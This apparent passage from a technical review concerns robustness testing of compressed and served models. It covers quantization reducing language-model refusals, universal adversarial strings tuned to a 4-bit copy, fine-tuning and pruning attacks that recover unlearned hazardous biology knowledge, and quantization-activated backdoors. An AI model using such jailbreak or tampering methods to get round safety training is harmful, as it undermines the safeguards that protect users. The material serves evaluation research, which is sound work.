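Rounding turns activation functions into staircases, which also slows verification because methods built for straight lines must handle a huge number of flat pieces. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated the network into logical constraints on individual bits, and made this up to a thousand times faster than earlier tools. They also proved that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, which suggested that quantized networks are fundamentally harder to verify than exact ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, showed that at a fixed precision the problem is only NP-complete, as it is for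 exact networks. The earlier proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits, which no real chip supports.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to certify. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, compute interval bounds for the quantized network during training and adjust the weights to improve those bounds. Their complete verification procedure runs on graphics processors.

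Another approach keeps the reference model's proof and bounds the difference between the reference and quantized models. *Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on the error at each neuron when fixed-point numbers replace floating-point ones. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a sound and complete method for checking a proposed bound on the quantization error, and *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses the same error using zonotopes, a more elaborate kind of range. If each score differs between the models by at most $e$ for every image within $\epsilon$, the margin differs by at most $2e$. A proof that the reference model's margin stays above $2e$ therefore also proves that the quantized model is robust for those images.

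These proofs still assume that the device rounds as the verifier expects, which the disagreements between Shin's 8-bit devices show is not guaranteed.

The most direct way to achieve practical soundness is to verify the program itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks written in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. One task concerns SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, which in exact arithmetic never falls as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger $x$. On average, the verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the tasks and wrong ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

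### What a certificate for the reference model is worth

If the owner trained the network honestly and runs it in 32-bit arithmetic, a certificate from a verifier that ignores rounding is still strong evidence of robustness, and stronger evidence than a failed PGD attack. Jia and Rinard found exceptions, but they had to prepare the starting image as well as the perturbation. Murray found none among ordinary test images at useful distances.

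A robustness certificate for the original model does not apply to an 8-bit copy unless the owner bounds the quantization error or verifies the copy itself. If the model comes from an untrusted supplier, the certificate offers little protection even at 32 bits, because the supplier may have chosen weights that magnify rounding errors. The buyer needs a verifier that accounts for the arithmetic of the device that will run the model.

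Even a practically sound certificate applies only to the weights that the verifier analysed, so the owner still needs integrity checks against bit flips.

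## Compressed and altered language models under adversarial prompts

Prompts have no natural equivalent of the $\epsilon$ that limits changes to an image. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a token can't change by 0.03. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its effect on meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, and a paraphrase can replace every word without changing what the request means.

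An adversarial prompt, often called a jailbreak, is meant to make a model fulfil a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some prompts place the request inside a story, and others add a string of text found by an automated search. Researchers usually limit the attacker's resources instead of the distance between the original and altered inputs, for example by capping the added text at 20 tokens or requiring one string to work on many requests.

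There is also no correct label to check, so the reply itself has to be judged. The simplest method searches it for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". A better one uses a second language model to judge whether the reply does what the request asked. In one experiment in *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), the phrase search counted 80% of a 4-bit model's replies as compliant, while the judge model counted only 46%. People and judge models can disagree too. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the judge model labelled 21.1% of one model's replies harmful, while the author labelled 38.3% harmful. Many of those replies reached a 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a comparison between two versions of a model needs the same judge for both.

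### Refusals after compression

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. Kadadekar tested six models of up to about 7 billion weights in 51 combinations of model and number format. In ten combinations, refusal of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a measure of text quality held up. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to choose the 4-bit values.

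In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. Compression is unlikely to improve a model's writing that much, so the score, which measures similarity to reference texts, may reflect a change of style. The result for Llama 3.2 3B is more convincing because its score moved by less than a point, while refusal fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ.

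In the formats used by the program llama.cpp, refusal changed by at most 2.7 points in all 22 combinations from Q4_K_M (about 5 bits per weight) up to 8 bits. Refusal results from the original model would have been a good estimate for these copies but a very poor one for some of the AWQ and GPTQ copies, and the developer couldn't have used the quality score to tell the two groups apart.

Quantizing the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens a model has already read, can have a similar effect. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts from the HarmBench test set. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them before quantization, 64.4% with an 8-bit cache, 65.0% at 4 bits, 76.6% at 3 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. As with image classifiers, the average can stay stable while many individual results change. With a 4-bit cache,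 Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model complied with 20.2% of the prompts it had previously refused.

### Loss of safety or loss of ability

A model that has forgotten how to write may also stop refusing. Agnihotri and colleagues measured both kinds of loss on two small models, with these results in percent:

| Model and measure | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
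|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, explicit instructions followed | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary user requests fulfilled | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests fulfilled | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent replies | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 42.0 |
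| Qwen3-1.7B, coding problems solved | 41.5 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 9.2 |

The plain 4-bit version of the 4B model still followed explicit instructions, so its greater tendency to deceive looks like a loss of safety, although it also got worse at ordinary requests. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose 4.3 points on 300 prompts, but this could be chance.

Most of the large apparent rise in the 1.7B model's harmfulness comes from incoherent text. A repetition check marked 42% of the 4-bit replies to harmful requests as incoherent, leaving 58% coherent. The judge counted 77.6% of replies as fulfilling the request, so at least 19.6% of all replies were judged harmful but were incoherent. The share that was both harmful and coherent could have risen by at most 4.4 points, from at least 53.6% to at most 58%. The check is crude and may have flagged some readable but repetitive answers. *Safety Measurements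 for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) similarly found that judges are unreliable on incoherent replies from fine-tuned models.

### Why the studies disagree

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes earlier findings on post-training quantization as inconclusive and cites one study in which moderate quantization improved resistance to jailbreaks. Quantization-aware training weakened safety more consistently. It involves further training, and even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

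Kaya's experiment, published in November 2026, offers the best explanation so far for the mixed results on post-training quantization. Kaya tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights in two ways. In the first test, Kaya supplied the opening eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued the reply. In the second, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts freely. Quantization to 4 bits significantly changed the results for two of the models, in opposite directions. The table shows the change in the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

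| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The 4-bit Llama had not simply become safer. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks.

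To find out whether any disturbance of this size would have done the same, Kaya took the default format's rounding error $E$ and built other versions of each model from it. Some added a shuffled copy of $E$ or random noise of equal size, and others added the real error multiplied by a number $a$. If $r(\theta)$ is the model's tendency to comply, then for small errors

$$r(\theta + aE) \approx r(\theta) + a\, \nabla r \cdot E$$

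On this approximation, doubling the error doubles the shift, reversing the error reverses the shift, and the shifts from random errors average to zero because those errors point in no particular direction. The results were close to these predictions. The shift was nearly proportional to $a$ between −1 and 2, and the average shift across the six random versions of each model was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The approximation fits Llama less well, because the three shuffled errors alone lowered its compliance by an average of 4.8 points.

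Refusal therefore depends on which way each weight is rounded, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. This may be why Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 23 percentage points, while Kaya found no significant change with AWQ. They also used different prompts, with plain harmful requests in Kadadekar's refusal test and jailbreaks in Kaya's. Both found little change with Q4_K_M.

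Quantized models are usually checked by how well they predict ordinary text, but this check can miss changes in how they respond to jailbreaks. A Llama with half the real rounding error scored almost the same on it, yet its rate of complying with jailbreaks was 5.8 points lower. Individual verdicts are also a poor guide to the overall rate, which did not change significantly in the test with replies already begun, even though the 8-bit copies received a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts. All of these studies used fairly small models, and the review cited above reports that larger ones behave more consistently.

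### Prompts tuned to the compressed copy

An attacker can search for new text that works on the compressed copy but not on the original, as DIVA does with images, rather than use existing jailbreaks. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a single 20-token string that would have this effect on any harmful request to Qwen3-4B. They used 24 requests to search for the string and 426 others to test it.

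Without the string, the 4-bit copy complied with 44.1% of the test requests and the original with 35.9%. With the string, the rates were 46.2% and 32.6%. The gap widened from 8.2 to 13.6 points mainly because the original complied less often, while the 4-bit copy gave only about nine more harmful answers. The string mostly made the copy open with a compliant phrase, which is why the phrase search gave a figure of 80%.

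PrecisionDiff, the differential attack on language models described earlier, succeeded far more often, but it searched separately for each request and judged only the first sentence of the reply. A universal string that reliably produces full harmful answers from the compressed copy alone remains undemonstrated. Even this weak one would mislead a developer who tested it only on the original, where it seems to make the model safer. (Backdoors that quantization activates are a stronger threat, but require control of the weights.)

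### Changing weights to anticipate unseen prompts

Testers can also change a model's weights deliberately to learn what behaviour prompts might elicit. There are more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so failing to find a harmful prompt is weak evidence that none exists. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering with a model gives a better indication of its worst behaviour than searching for prompts does.

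One study tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, trained with eight "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It attacked each version with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, applying each attack separately. Two kinds of tampering altered the model's internal activations, one pruned 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it briefly. For the best version from each of four methods, the table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge (guessing scores 0.25) and a rating of general writing ability.

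| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Writing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Only TAR resisted tampering, but the model it produced had largely lost the ability to write fluently. For six of the eight methods, a single training update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points. So little text is very unlikely to have retaught the subject, which suggests the knowledge was probably still in the models.

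The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Che and colleagues then tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks, including attacks not used to make the prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used four other prompt attacks as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks didn't improve predictions of the average result, and their success on one biology test did little to predict their success on another.

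Prompt tests set a lower limit on how badly a model can behave. Fine-tuning usually gives a higher figure than any known prompt, which suits a cautious evaluator. That figure isn't a guaranteed upper limit, and it may be far too pessimistic for a model that outsiders can reach only through prompts. With representation rerouting, for example, prompts recovered 2 points of accuracy and tampering recovered 40. If anyone can download the weights, the higher figure measures the risk directly, and testing only the published version misses that risk.

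Che and colleagues also attacked nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine, but nine models were too few to show whether success with one type of attack predicted success with the other. *TamperBench* (2026) provides common tools for such tests and, like Che and colleagues, measures general ability alongside harm.

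### Serving software

A server can change a model's answers even when the weights are fixed, because it processes several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of floating-point additions. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. On three small models, automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety verdicts changed, but a manual review of 63 suspicious cases confirmed only 17, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%.

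Across 15 models, answers changed at rates from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. Of 55 answers that had changed earlier, 22 changed again on standard software and none on software designed to give the same result at any batch size. Batching is therefore a minor concern for average refusal rates, but it matters more when a tester needs to reproduce a particular failure.

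### What an API actually serves

Many people use open models through an API, a paid connection to a provider's server, and can't inspect the weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether such a service matches the published model. The tester collects several replies to each prompt from the reference model $P$ and the service $Q$, and estimates

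$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y'_P)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

where $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same character. If the service runs the reference model, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero.

In summer 2024, 11 of 31 Llama services from nine companies failed the test against Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. One company's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The test doesn't identify the cause. That company's replies were less varied than the reference model's, which a change in sampling settings could also produce. *DiFR* (2025) likewise warns that a provider can differ from the reference because of heavy quantization or a harmless choice in how it formats the conversation.

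Later audits distinguished altered models from substituted ones. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from their one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound". Of 96 services on the marketplace OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One service advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the provider for Maverick, the token counts for four in ten requests matched that service's, so a safety test run that way would have mixed answers from two models. Of the other three mismatches, one looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unexplained.

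A quantized copy can match its original's identity and still behave differently, because it resembles the original more than it resembles any other model. In Parikh's second test, 22 of the 96 services differed significantly from other providers of the same model. Some providers also add hidden text before the user's message, which can alter refusals without any change to the weights. This text shows up as extra tokens. *AgentProv* (2026) found a constant number of extra tokens in nine of 75 services, although five of those nine had only one.

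Substitution seems much more common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Four of the 11 resembled another developer's model, while the rest looked like a different version of the advertised model or a related one. Unlike Gao and colleagues or Parikh, they also measured responses to adversarial prompts. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller.

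The errors go in both directions, so no standard correction would fix them. Zhang and colleagues found 187 research papers that used services of this kind, and any safety results in those papers may come from a different model than the one named.

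## The case for testing several factors together, and how to do it

The argument for multi-factor evaluation has four premises:

1. Developers usually test one version of a model and deploy another.
2. Two versions with the same clean accuracy can differ in robustness.
3. The effects of an input perturbation and a model change can add up past a threshold, or interact.
4. Some attackers can change both the input and the model, or exploit a change that the owner made.

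If these premises hold, a study that varies only one factor doesn't set an upper limit on the risk to the deployed model. Each faces a serious objection, and the argument is stronger for some systems than for others.

### The version that runs

An owner might object that testing compressed copies would mostly repeat work already done, because they often behave almost exactly like the original. In AERIAL, the study of EEG decoders, 8-bit networks closely matched their reference models under both direct and transferred attacks. Rane's strict 32-bit conversions never changed a decision.

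These results are for particular builds, though. Rane also found standard 8-bit conversions of EfficientNet that lost at least 9 points of accuracy, and nobody could have identified the faithful copies without running them. Rehman and Shafique, who ran AERIAL, don't extend their findings to other quantization schemes or chips. The objection is still a good reason to run fewer tests on copies that closely match the original, for example one strong direct attack instead of a full set.

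### Clean accuracy as a proxy

AERIAL also suggests that clean accuracy is a reasonable guide to robustness, since every version that kept its clean accuracy was about as robust to direct PGD as the reference model. There is little evidence so far that compressing an image classifier without tampering makes it much less robust to direct attacks if its clean accuracy is unchanged.

Performance on ordinary inputs fails as a guide to robustness when an attacker chooses the model change. For example, the bit flips of Ghavami and colleagues undid most of the measured benefit of adversarial training but barely changed clean accuracy. The guide can also fail when a language model is compressed without malicious intent. In Kadadekar's results, text quality held up while refusals fell.

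### Isolating causes

One argument for single-factor studies is that varying one thing at a time isolates causes. If a developer compresses a model, attacks it and sees accuracy fall, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

Comparing only the original model with a compressed and attacked copy doesn't separate the effects of compression and attack. A factorial experiment does, because it also tests each change alone. It also shows whether the effect of one change depends on the other, which a single-factor study can't do. In Dangarikar and Merkel's experiment with faulty memory, PGD did more damage to an unpruned network when 40% of its weights were faulty than when all were intact, a difference that a study of the intact network alone would have missed.

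The case for testing factors together doesn't depend on large interactions, for which the evidence is limited. In the earlier two-input example, the effects on the score only added up, but their sum was enough to flip the answer. Testing each factor separately would have found no errors.

### Attackers with easier routes

An attacker who can rewrite a model's weights in memory may not need to perturb an image. They could crash the program or, after taking over the computer, replace the model's answers directly. A combined attack is needlessly complicated for someone who already has access to the computer and only wants to cause disruption.

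A malicious supplier controls the weights before delivery but may have no access to the buyer's computer afterwards, so sending inputs may be the only way to trigger the hidden behaviour. Pang and colleagues consider this threat realistic because the cost of training pushes developers to reuse pre-trained networks, most of which, they write, come from untrusted third parties. DIVA's attacker doesn't alter any weights, but exploits the difference created when the owner compresses the model. These studies show that combined attacks are possible, but don't measure how often anyone uses them.

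### What follows for single-factor results

Let $R(\theta, \epsilon)$ be the share of inputs on which an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ can make model $\theta$ err. A standard robustness test estimates $R(\theta_0, \epsilon)$ for the reference model $\theta_0$. If the attacker can choose any model in a set that includes $\theta_0$, the risk is at least $R(\theta_0, \epsilon)$. If the owner has replaced $\theta_0$ with a compressed copy $\theta_D$, the risk is $R(\theta_D, \epsilon)$, which may be higher or lower. The reference result is not an upper limit in either case unless someone has bounded the difference between the models.

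Tsai and colleagues call testing either kind of perturbation alone "myopic" and warn that it can give a false sense of robustness. Their experiment supports this only for small networks on MNIST, but the logic of the warning doesn't depend on the experiment. The warning also doesn't imply that deployed models are generally less robust than tests suggest. A single-factor result is still valid for the model and attack tested.

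### Main effects and interactions

The simplest multi-factor experiment has two factors with two settings each. Let $y_{ab}$ be the error rate, with $a = 1$ if the input is under attack and $b = 1$ if the model has changed. The four cells are $y_{00}$, $y_{10}$, $y_{01}$ and $y_{11}$.

Statisticians define a main effect as the effect of one factor averaged over the settings of the others, as documentation from the software company MathWorks explains. An interaction is present when the effect of one factor depends on the setting of another. For the attack, these are

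$$\text{main effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{10}-y_{00}) + (y_{11}-y_{01})\big]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (y_{11}-y_{01}) - (y_{10}-y_{00}) = y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00}$$

In the experiment with faulty memory, the unpruned network's error rate was 1.65% with neither PGD nor faults, 8.83% with PGD alone, 29.59% with faults alone and 39.53% with both. The main effects were therefore about 8.6 points for PGD and 29.3 points for the faults, and the interaction was 2.8 points.

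A main effect is an average, so it can hide large effects that cancel out. If quantization raises the error rate by 20 points under one attack and lowers it by 20 points under another, its main effect across the two attacks is zero. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each combination they tested as well as the averages.

### More than the sum, or less

The sign of an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. The lecture notes *Interaction* (2023) give an example in which the risk of a disease is 2% with neither of two factors, 5% with one, 4% with the other and 10% with both. Adding the separate increases to the 2% baseline predicts 7%, so the interaction is positive on an additive scale. But one factor multiplies the risk by 2.5 and the other by 2, which predicts 10%, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale.

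Pang and colleagues' skin-image experiment, described earlier, raises the same problem. Average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 when the attack changed only the input, about 0.4 when it changed only the model, and above 0.8 when it changed both. They don't report the average confidence before any attack, so the calculation has to assume a value for it.

Suppose the probability of success was 0.01 with neither change. On the probability scale, the input change adds 0.24 and the model change adds 0.39, so the predicted probability for the two together is 0.64. The actual probability was at least 0.16 higher, so the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects.

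Now take the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The starting value is −4.60. The input change raises it by 3.50 and the model change by 4.19, for a predicted total of 3.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96. On this scale, a joint confidence of 0.8 is less than the sum. The lecture notes express the same comparison through odds ratios, which divide the odds in each cell by the starting odds:

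$$\frac{OR_{11}}{OR_{10} \times OR_{01}} = \frac{396}{33 \times 66} \approx 0.18$$

A value below 1 means a negative interaction. The answer also depends on the assumed starting confidence:

| Confidence before any attack | Predicted by adding probabilities | Predicted by adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The true value may have been near 0.02. The network chose among seven diagnoses and was 88% accurate. If its average confidence in the correct label was similar, the six wrong labels shared about 0.12, or 0.02 each. Adding log-odds then predicts a joint confidence of 0.92. The reported "above 0.8" could mean 0.85, which is below that prediction, or 0.95, which is above it, so the published figures don't settle whether the two changes reinforced each other on the log-odds scale.

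The log-odds scale suits a classifier because, with two classes, the log-odds of a label equal the margin between the two scores. Adding effects in log-odds is therefore the same as adding effects on the margin. Researchers should compute the log-odds for each image before averaging, because the order changes the result. Confidences of 0.50 and 0.98 average 0.74, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.875.

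Combining two attacks is also different from coordinating them. Pang and colleagues optimized the input and the model together, so their joint result includes the benefit of coordination. An ordinary two-by-two design would prepare the input change and the model change separately, then apply both at once. Running both versions would show how much coordination adds.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2018) reviews the arguments for additive and multiplicative scales. For robustness tests, the choice of scale depends on the purpose. An operator estimating how many extra failures to expect needs differences in error rates, while a researcher studying the mechanism learns more from scores. Readers can calculate an interaction in error rates or their log-odds from the four error rates, but they need the scores to calculate an interaction in margins.

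### An attack for every cell

An interaction combines four measurements, so one weak attack can create a large false interaction. In Gupta and Ajanthan's VGG-16 results, ordinary PGD lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 93.3 points but that of the version with binary weights and activations by only 11.7. The apparent interaction of −82 points would make binary arithmetic look like a very strong defence. With rescaled scores, which undo most of the gradient masking, PGD lowered accuracy by 93.3 and 89.7 points respectively. The interaction shrank to −3.6 points, which reflects the binary network's lower clean accuracy.

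The attacker's limits should be the same in every cell, but the attack's settings should suit the model. Attacking a saturated network requires rescaled scores, rounded activations require approximate gradients, and a noisy chip requires averaging. Rehman and Shafique made two checks that need little computation and that other researchers could apply to every version. In a pilot test of EEGNet, they ran PGD with 10, 20 and 50 steps and got the same average accuracy, 37.36%, each time, so more steps were unlikely to help. They also confirmed that PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at all four values of $\epsilon$.

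The choice of $\epsilon$ can also hide differences. Rehman and Shafique note that transfer efficiency approaches 1 as direct and transferred attacks both push accuracy towards its minimum. A test plan should include at least one $\epsilon$ at which the models still get a substantial share of inputs right.

Estimating an interaction also takes more data than a simple comparison. If the error rate in each cell is near 50% and the cells use separate samples of $n$ images, the 95% margin of error for the interaction is about $1.96/\sqrt{n}$, or 6.2 percentage points with 1,000 images per cell and 2 points with 10,000. Using the same images in every cell usually reduces this margin. In AERIAL, each of the nine people served as their own comparison, and pruning half the weights weakened transfer for all nine. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going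 the same way would be 1 in 256.

To measure the variation between training runs or between patterns of hardware faults, researchers have to train several networks or sample several fault patterns. Using more images doesn't remove that variation.

### Direct, transfer and differential results

One figure for "robustness" can't describe a deployed model, because attackers have access to different versions. A report should give at least these three results separately:

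| Result | Attack computed on | What counts as success | What the result helps estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the deployed model | the deployed model errs | damage by an attacker who has that model |
| Transfer | the reference model | the deployed model errs | damage by an attacker who has only the original |
| Differential | both models | only the deployed model errs | errors that replaying the input on the reference model would miss |

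Confusing direct results with differential ones can be seriously misleading. Ordinary PGD fooled the 8-bit ResNet50 of Hao and colleagues on nearly every image, but on fewer than half did it fool that model and not the original. Someone who took this second, differential figure for a direct result would think that the model withstood most attacks. In AERIAL, direct results alone would have hidden the effect of pruning on transfer.

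Reports also need to state which inputs each percentage covers. Hao and colleagues attacked only images that the relevant models classified correctly, while Rehman and Shafique calculated accuracy over all test inputs, including those the models misclassified without an attack. Reporting clean accuracy too helps readers convert between the two measures. Reports should also give the scale of $\epsilon$. AERIAL's limit of 0.005 applies to standardized brain signals, so it isn't comparable with a change of 0.005 in a pixel.

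A test report should identify the exact build, including the number format, the calibration data, the compiler version and the device. Otherwise, another team could repeat the test on an "8-bit ResNet-50" that classifies inputs differently.

### When to test on the device

Simulation is convenient because it provides gradients, and it may be accurate enough. The owner can check by running the same clean and attacked inputs through the simulation and the device and measuring how often their predictions differ. The difference in accuracy on those inputs can't exceed the share of predictions that differ, because one prediction can be right and the other wrong only if they differ.

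For EEGNet in AERIAL, the simulated and real 8-bit models agreed on 97.84% of attacked inputs, so their accuracy under attack could differ by at most 2.16 points. The actual difference was about 0.2 points. The 2.16-point limit applies only to the inputs compared.

Tests on the device matter most when the device's own software quantizes or compiles the model, when the hardware is noisy, or when the attack exploits small differences between versions. They also matter when the model comes from an untrusted supplier, since a backdoor may activate only on the device. If the device provides no gradients, the tester can compute attacked images in simulation and use them as starting points for a gradient-free search on the device.

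Testing on the device can change which version the owner ships. On AERIAL's Jetson computer, the 8-bit EEGNet took 2.09 times as long per input as the full-precision version, probably because part of it still ran in 32-bit arithmetic and the software had to keep converting between formats. The 8-bit ShallowConvNet was 26% faster than its full-precision version and used 21% less power. An owner who measured speed first might keep EEGNet at full precision and not need to test the 8-bit version for robustness.

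### Counting the tests

The practical objection to all this is that there are too many combinations. Suppose a company wants to know how four choices affect the robustness of an image classifier: 32-bit or 8-bit numbers, no pruning or 50%, a standard runtime or an optimizing compiler, and a server or a phone. These choices make 16 builds. For every build except the reference model, the company measures clean accuracy once and direct, transfer and differential results at three values of $\epsilon$, which makes ten cells. The reference model needs only four, because transfer and differential results require two versions. With three training runs, the total is

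$$3 \times (15 \times 10 + 4) = 462 \text{ cells}$$

For a small classifier, preparing the builds and running them on phones would probably take longer than computing the attacks. AERIAL's PGD settings, 20 steps and five restarts, require 100 gradients per image. A differential attack needs about twice as many because it uses two models, and the transfer tests can reuse images from the direct attack on the reference model. With 1,000 images, the whole plan takes about 41 million gradients. A graphics card that computed 1,000 a second would finish in less than 12 hours. The number of cells matters more for large language models, because each search takes much more computation.

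A fractional factorial design reduces the number of builds by testing a carefully chosen subset. The company could begin with these eight:

| Build | Numbers | Pruning | Software | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32-bit | none | standard | server |
| 2 | 8-bit | none | standard | phone |
| 3 | 32-bit | 50% | standard | phone |
| 4 | 8-bit | 50% | standard | server |
| 5 | 32-bit | none | optimized | phone |
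| 6 | 8-bit | none | optimized | server |
| 7 | 32-bit | 50% | optimized | server |
| 8 | 8-bit | 50% | optimized | phone |

The subset is balanced. For instance, four builds use 8-bit numbers, and of those four, two have pruning, two use the optimizing compiler and two run on the phone. To screen the choices, the company measures each build's clean accuracy and its accuracy under one well-tuned direct attack, which makes 16 cells. It then compares the average drop in accuracy across the four 8-bit builds with that across the four 32-bit builds. The difference estimates how much quantization strengthens or weakens the attack. The same calculation works for the other three choices.

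Testing fewer builds leaves some results ambiguous. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, describes a similar experiment that tested how four factors affect the stability of a chemical product in eight runs. It could separate the main effects from two-way interactions, but not all the two-way interactions from one another. In the company's plan, a larger drop in builds 1, 4, 5 and 8 could mean that quantization and pruning interact, or that the compiler and the device do. Testing the other eight builds would separate the two explanations.

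Suppose the screening shows that only quantization and pruning matter. The company can then fix the software and device at the settings it plans to ship, and test all four combinations of quantization and pruning in full. Including the reference model, this takes $3 \times (4 \times 10 + 4) = 132$ cells. The 16 screening cells bring the total to 148, about a third of the original plan.

The number of runs saved grows with the number of factors. ReliaSoft's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* notes that a full experiment on eight factors with two settings each needs 256 runs. It justifies smaller designs by the "sparsity of effects principle", the observation that a few main effects and low-order interactions usually explain most of the results, while interactions among many factors matter little.

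An attacker can deliberately violate this principle. One compiler-activated backdoor by Chen, Peng and colleagues worked in only one of six combinations of compiler and hardware, and a screening experiment that skipped that combination would have missed it. Screening is therefore suited to learning how design choices made in good faith affect robustness. Whatever the screening shows, the owner should directly attack the build that will ship.

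A company that supports thousands of phones can't test every one in full. It could instead group them by the routine they use for integer arithmetic, since Shin's devices gave identical 8-bit predictions when they used the same routine. It could then test one phone from each group thoroughly and check a small set of inputs on the rest.

### Official guidance and law

In a short section on quantized models in NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, Vassilev and colleagues write that these models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and acquire new ones. They also write that rounding errors reduce adversarial robustness, but AERIAL shows that this claim is too general. They warn about language models that become harmful only after quantization. They recommend monitoring quantized models continuously, but they don't tell developers in this section to attack the quantized version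 before release.

Other parts of the taxonomy, whose guidance is voluntary, support multi-factor evaluation more directly. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it, and that they evaluate properties such as accuracy and robustness together. They acknowledge that this takes more resources. They also warn that, for models that accept several types of input, a defence tested against changes to only one type is unlikely to be robust. The same reasoning applies to tests that change only the input or only the model.

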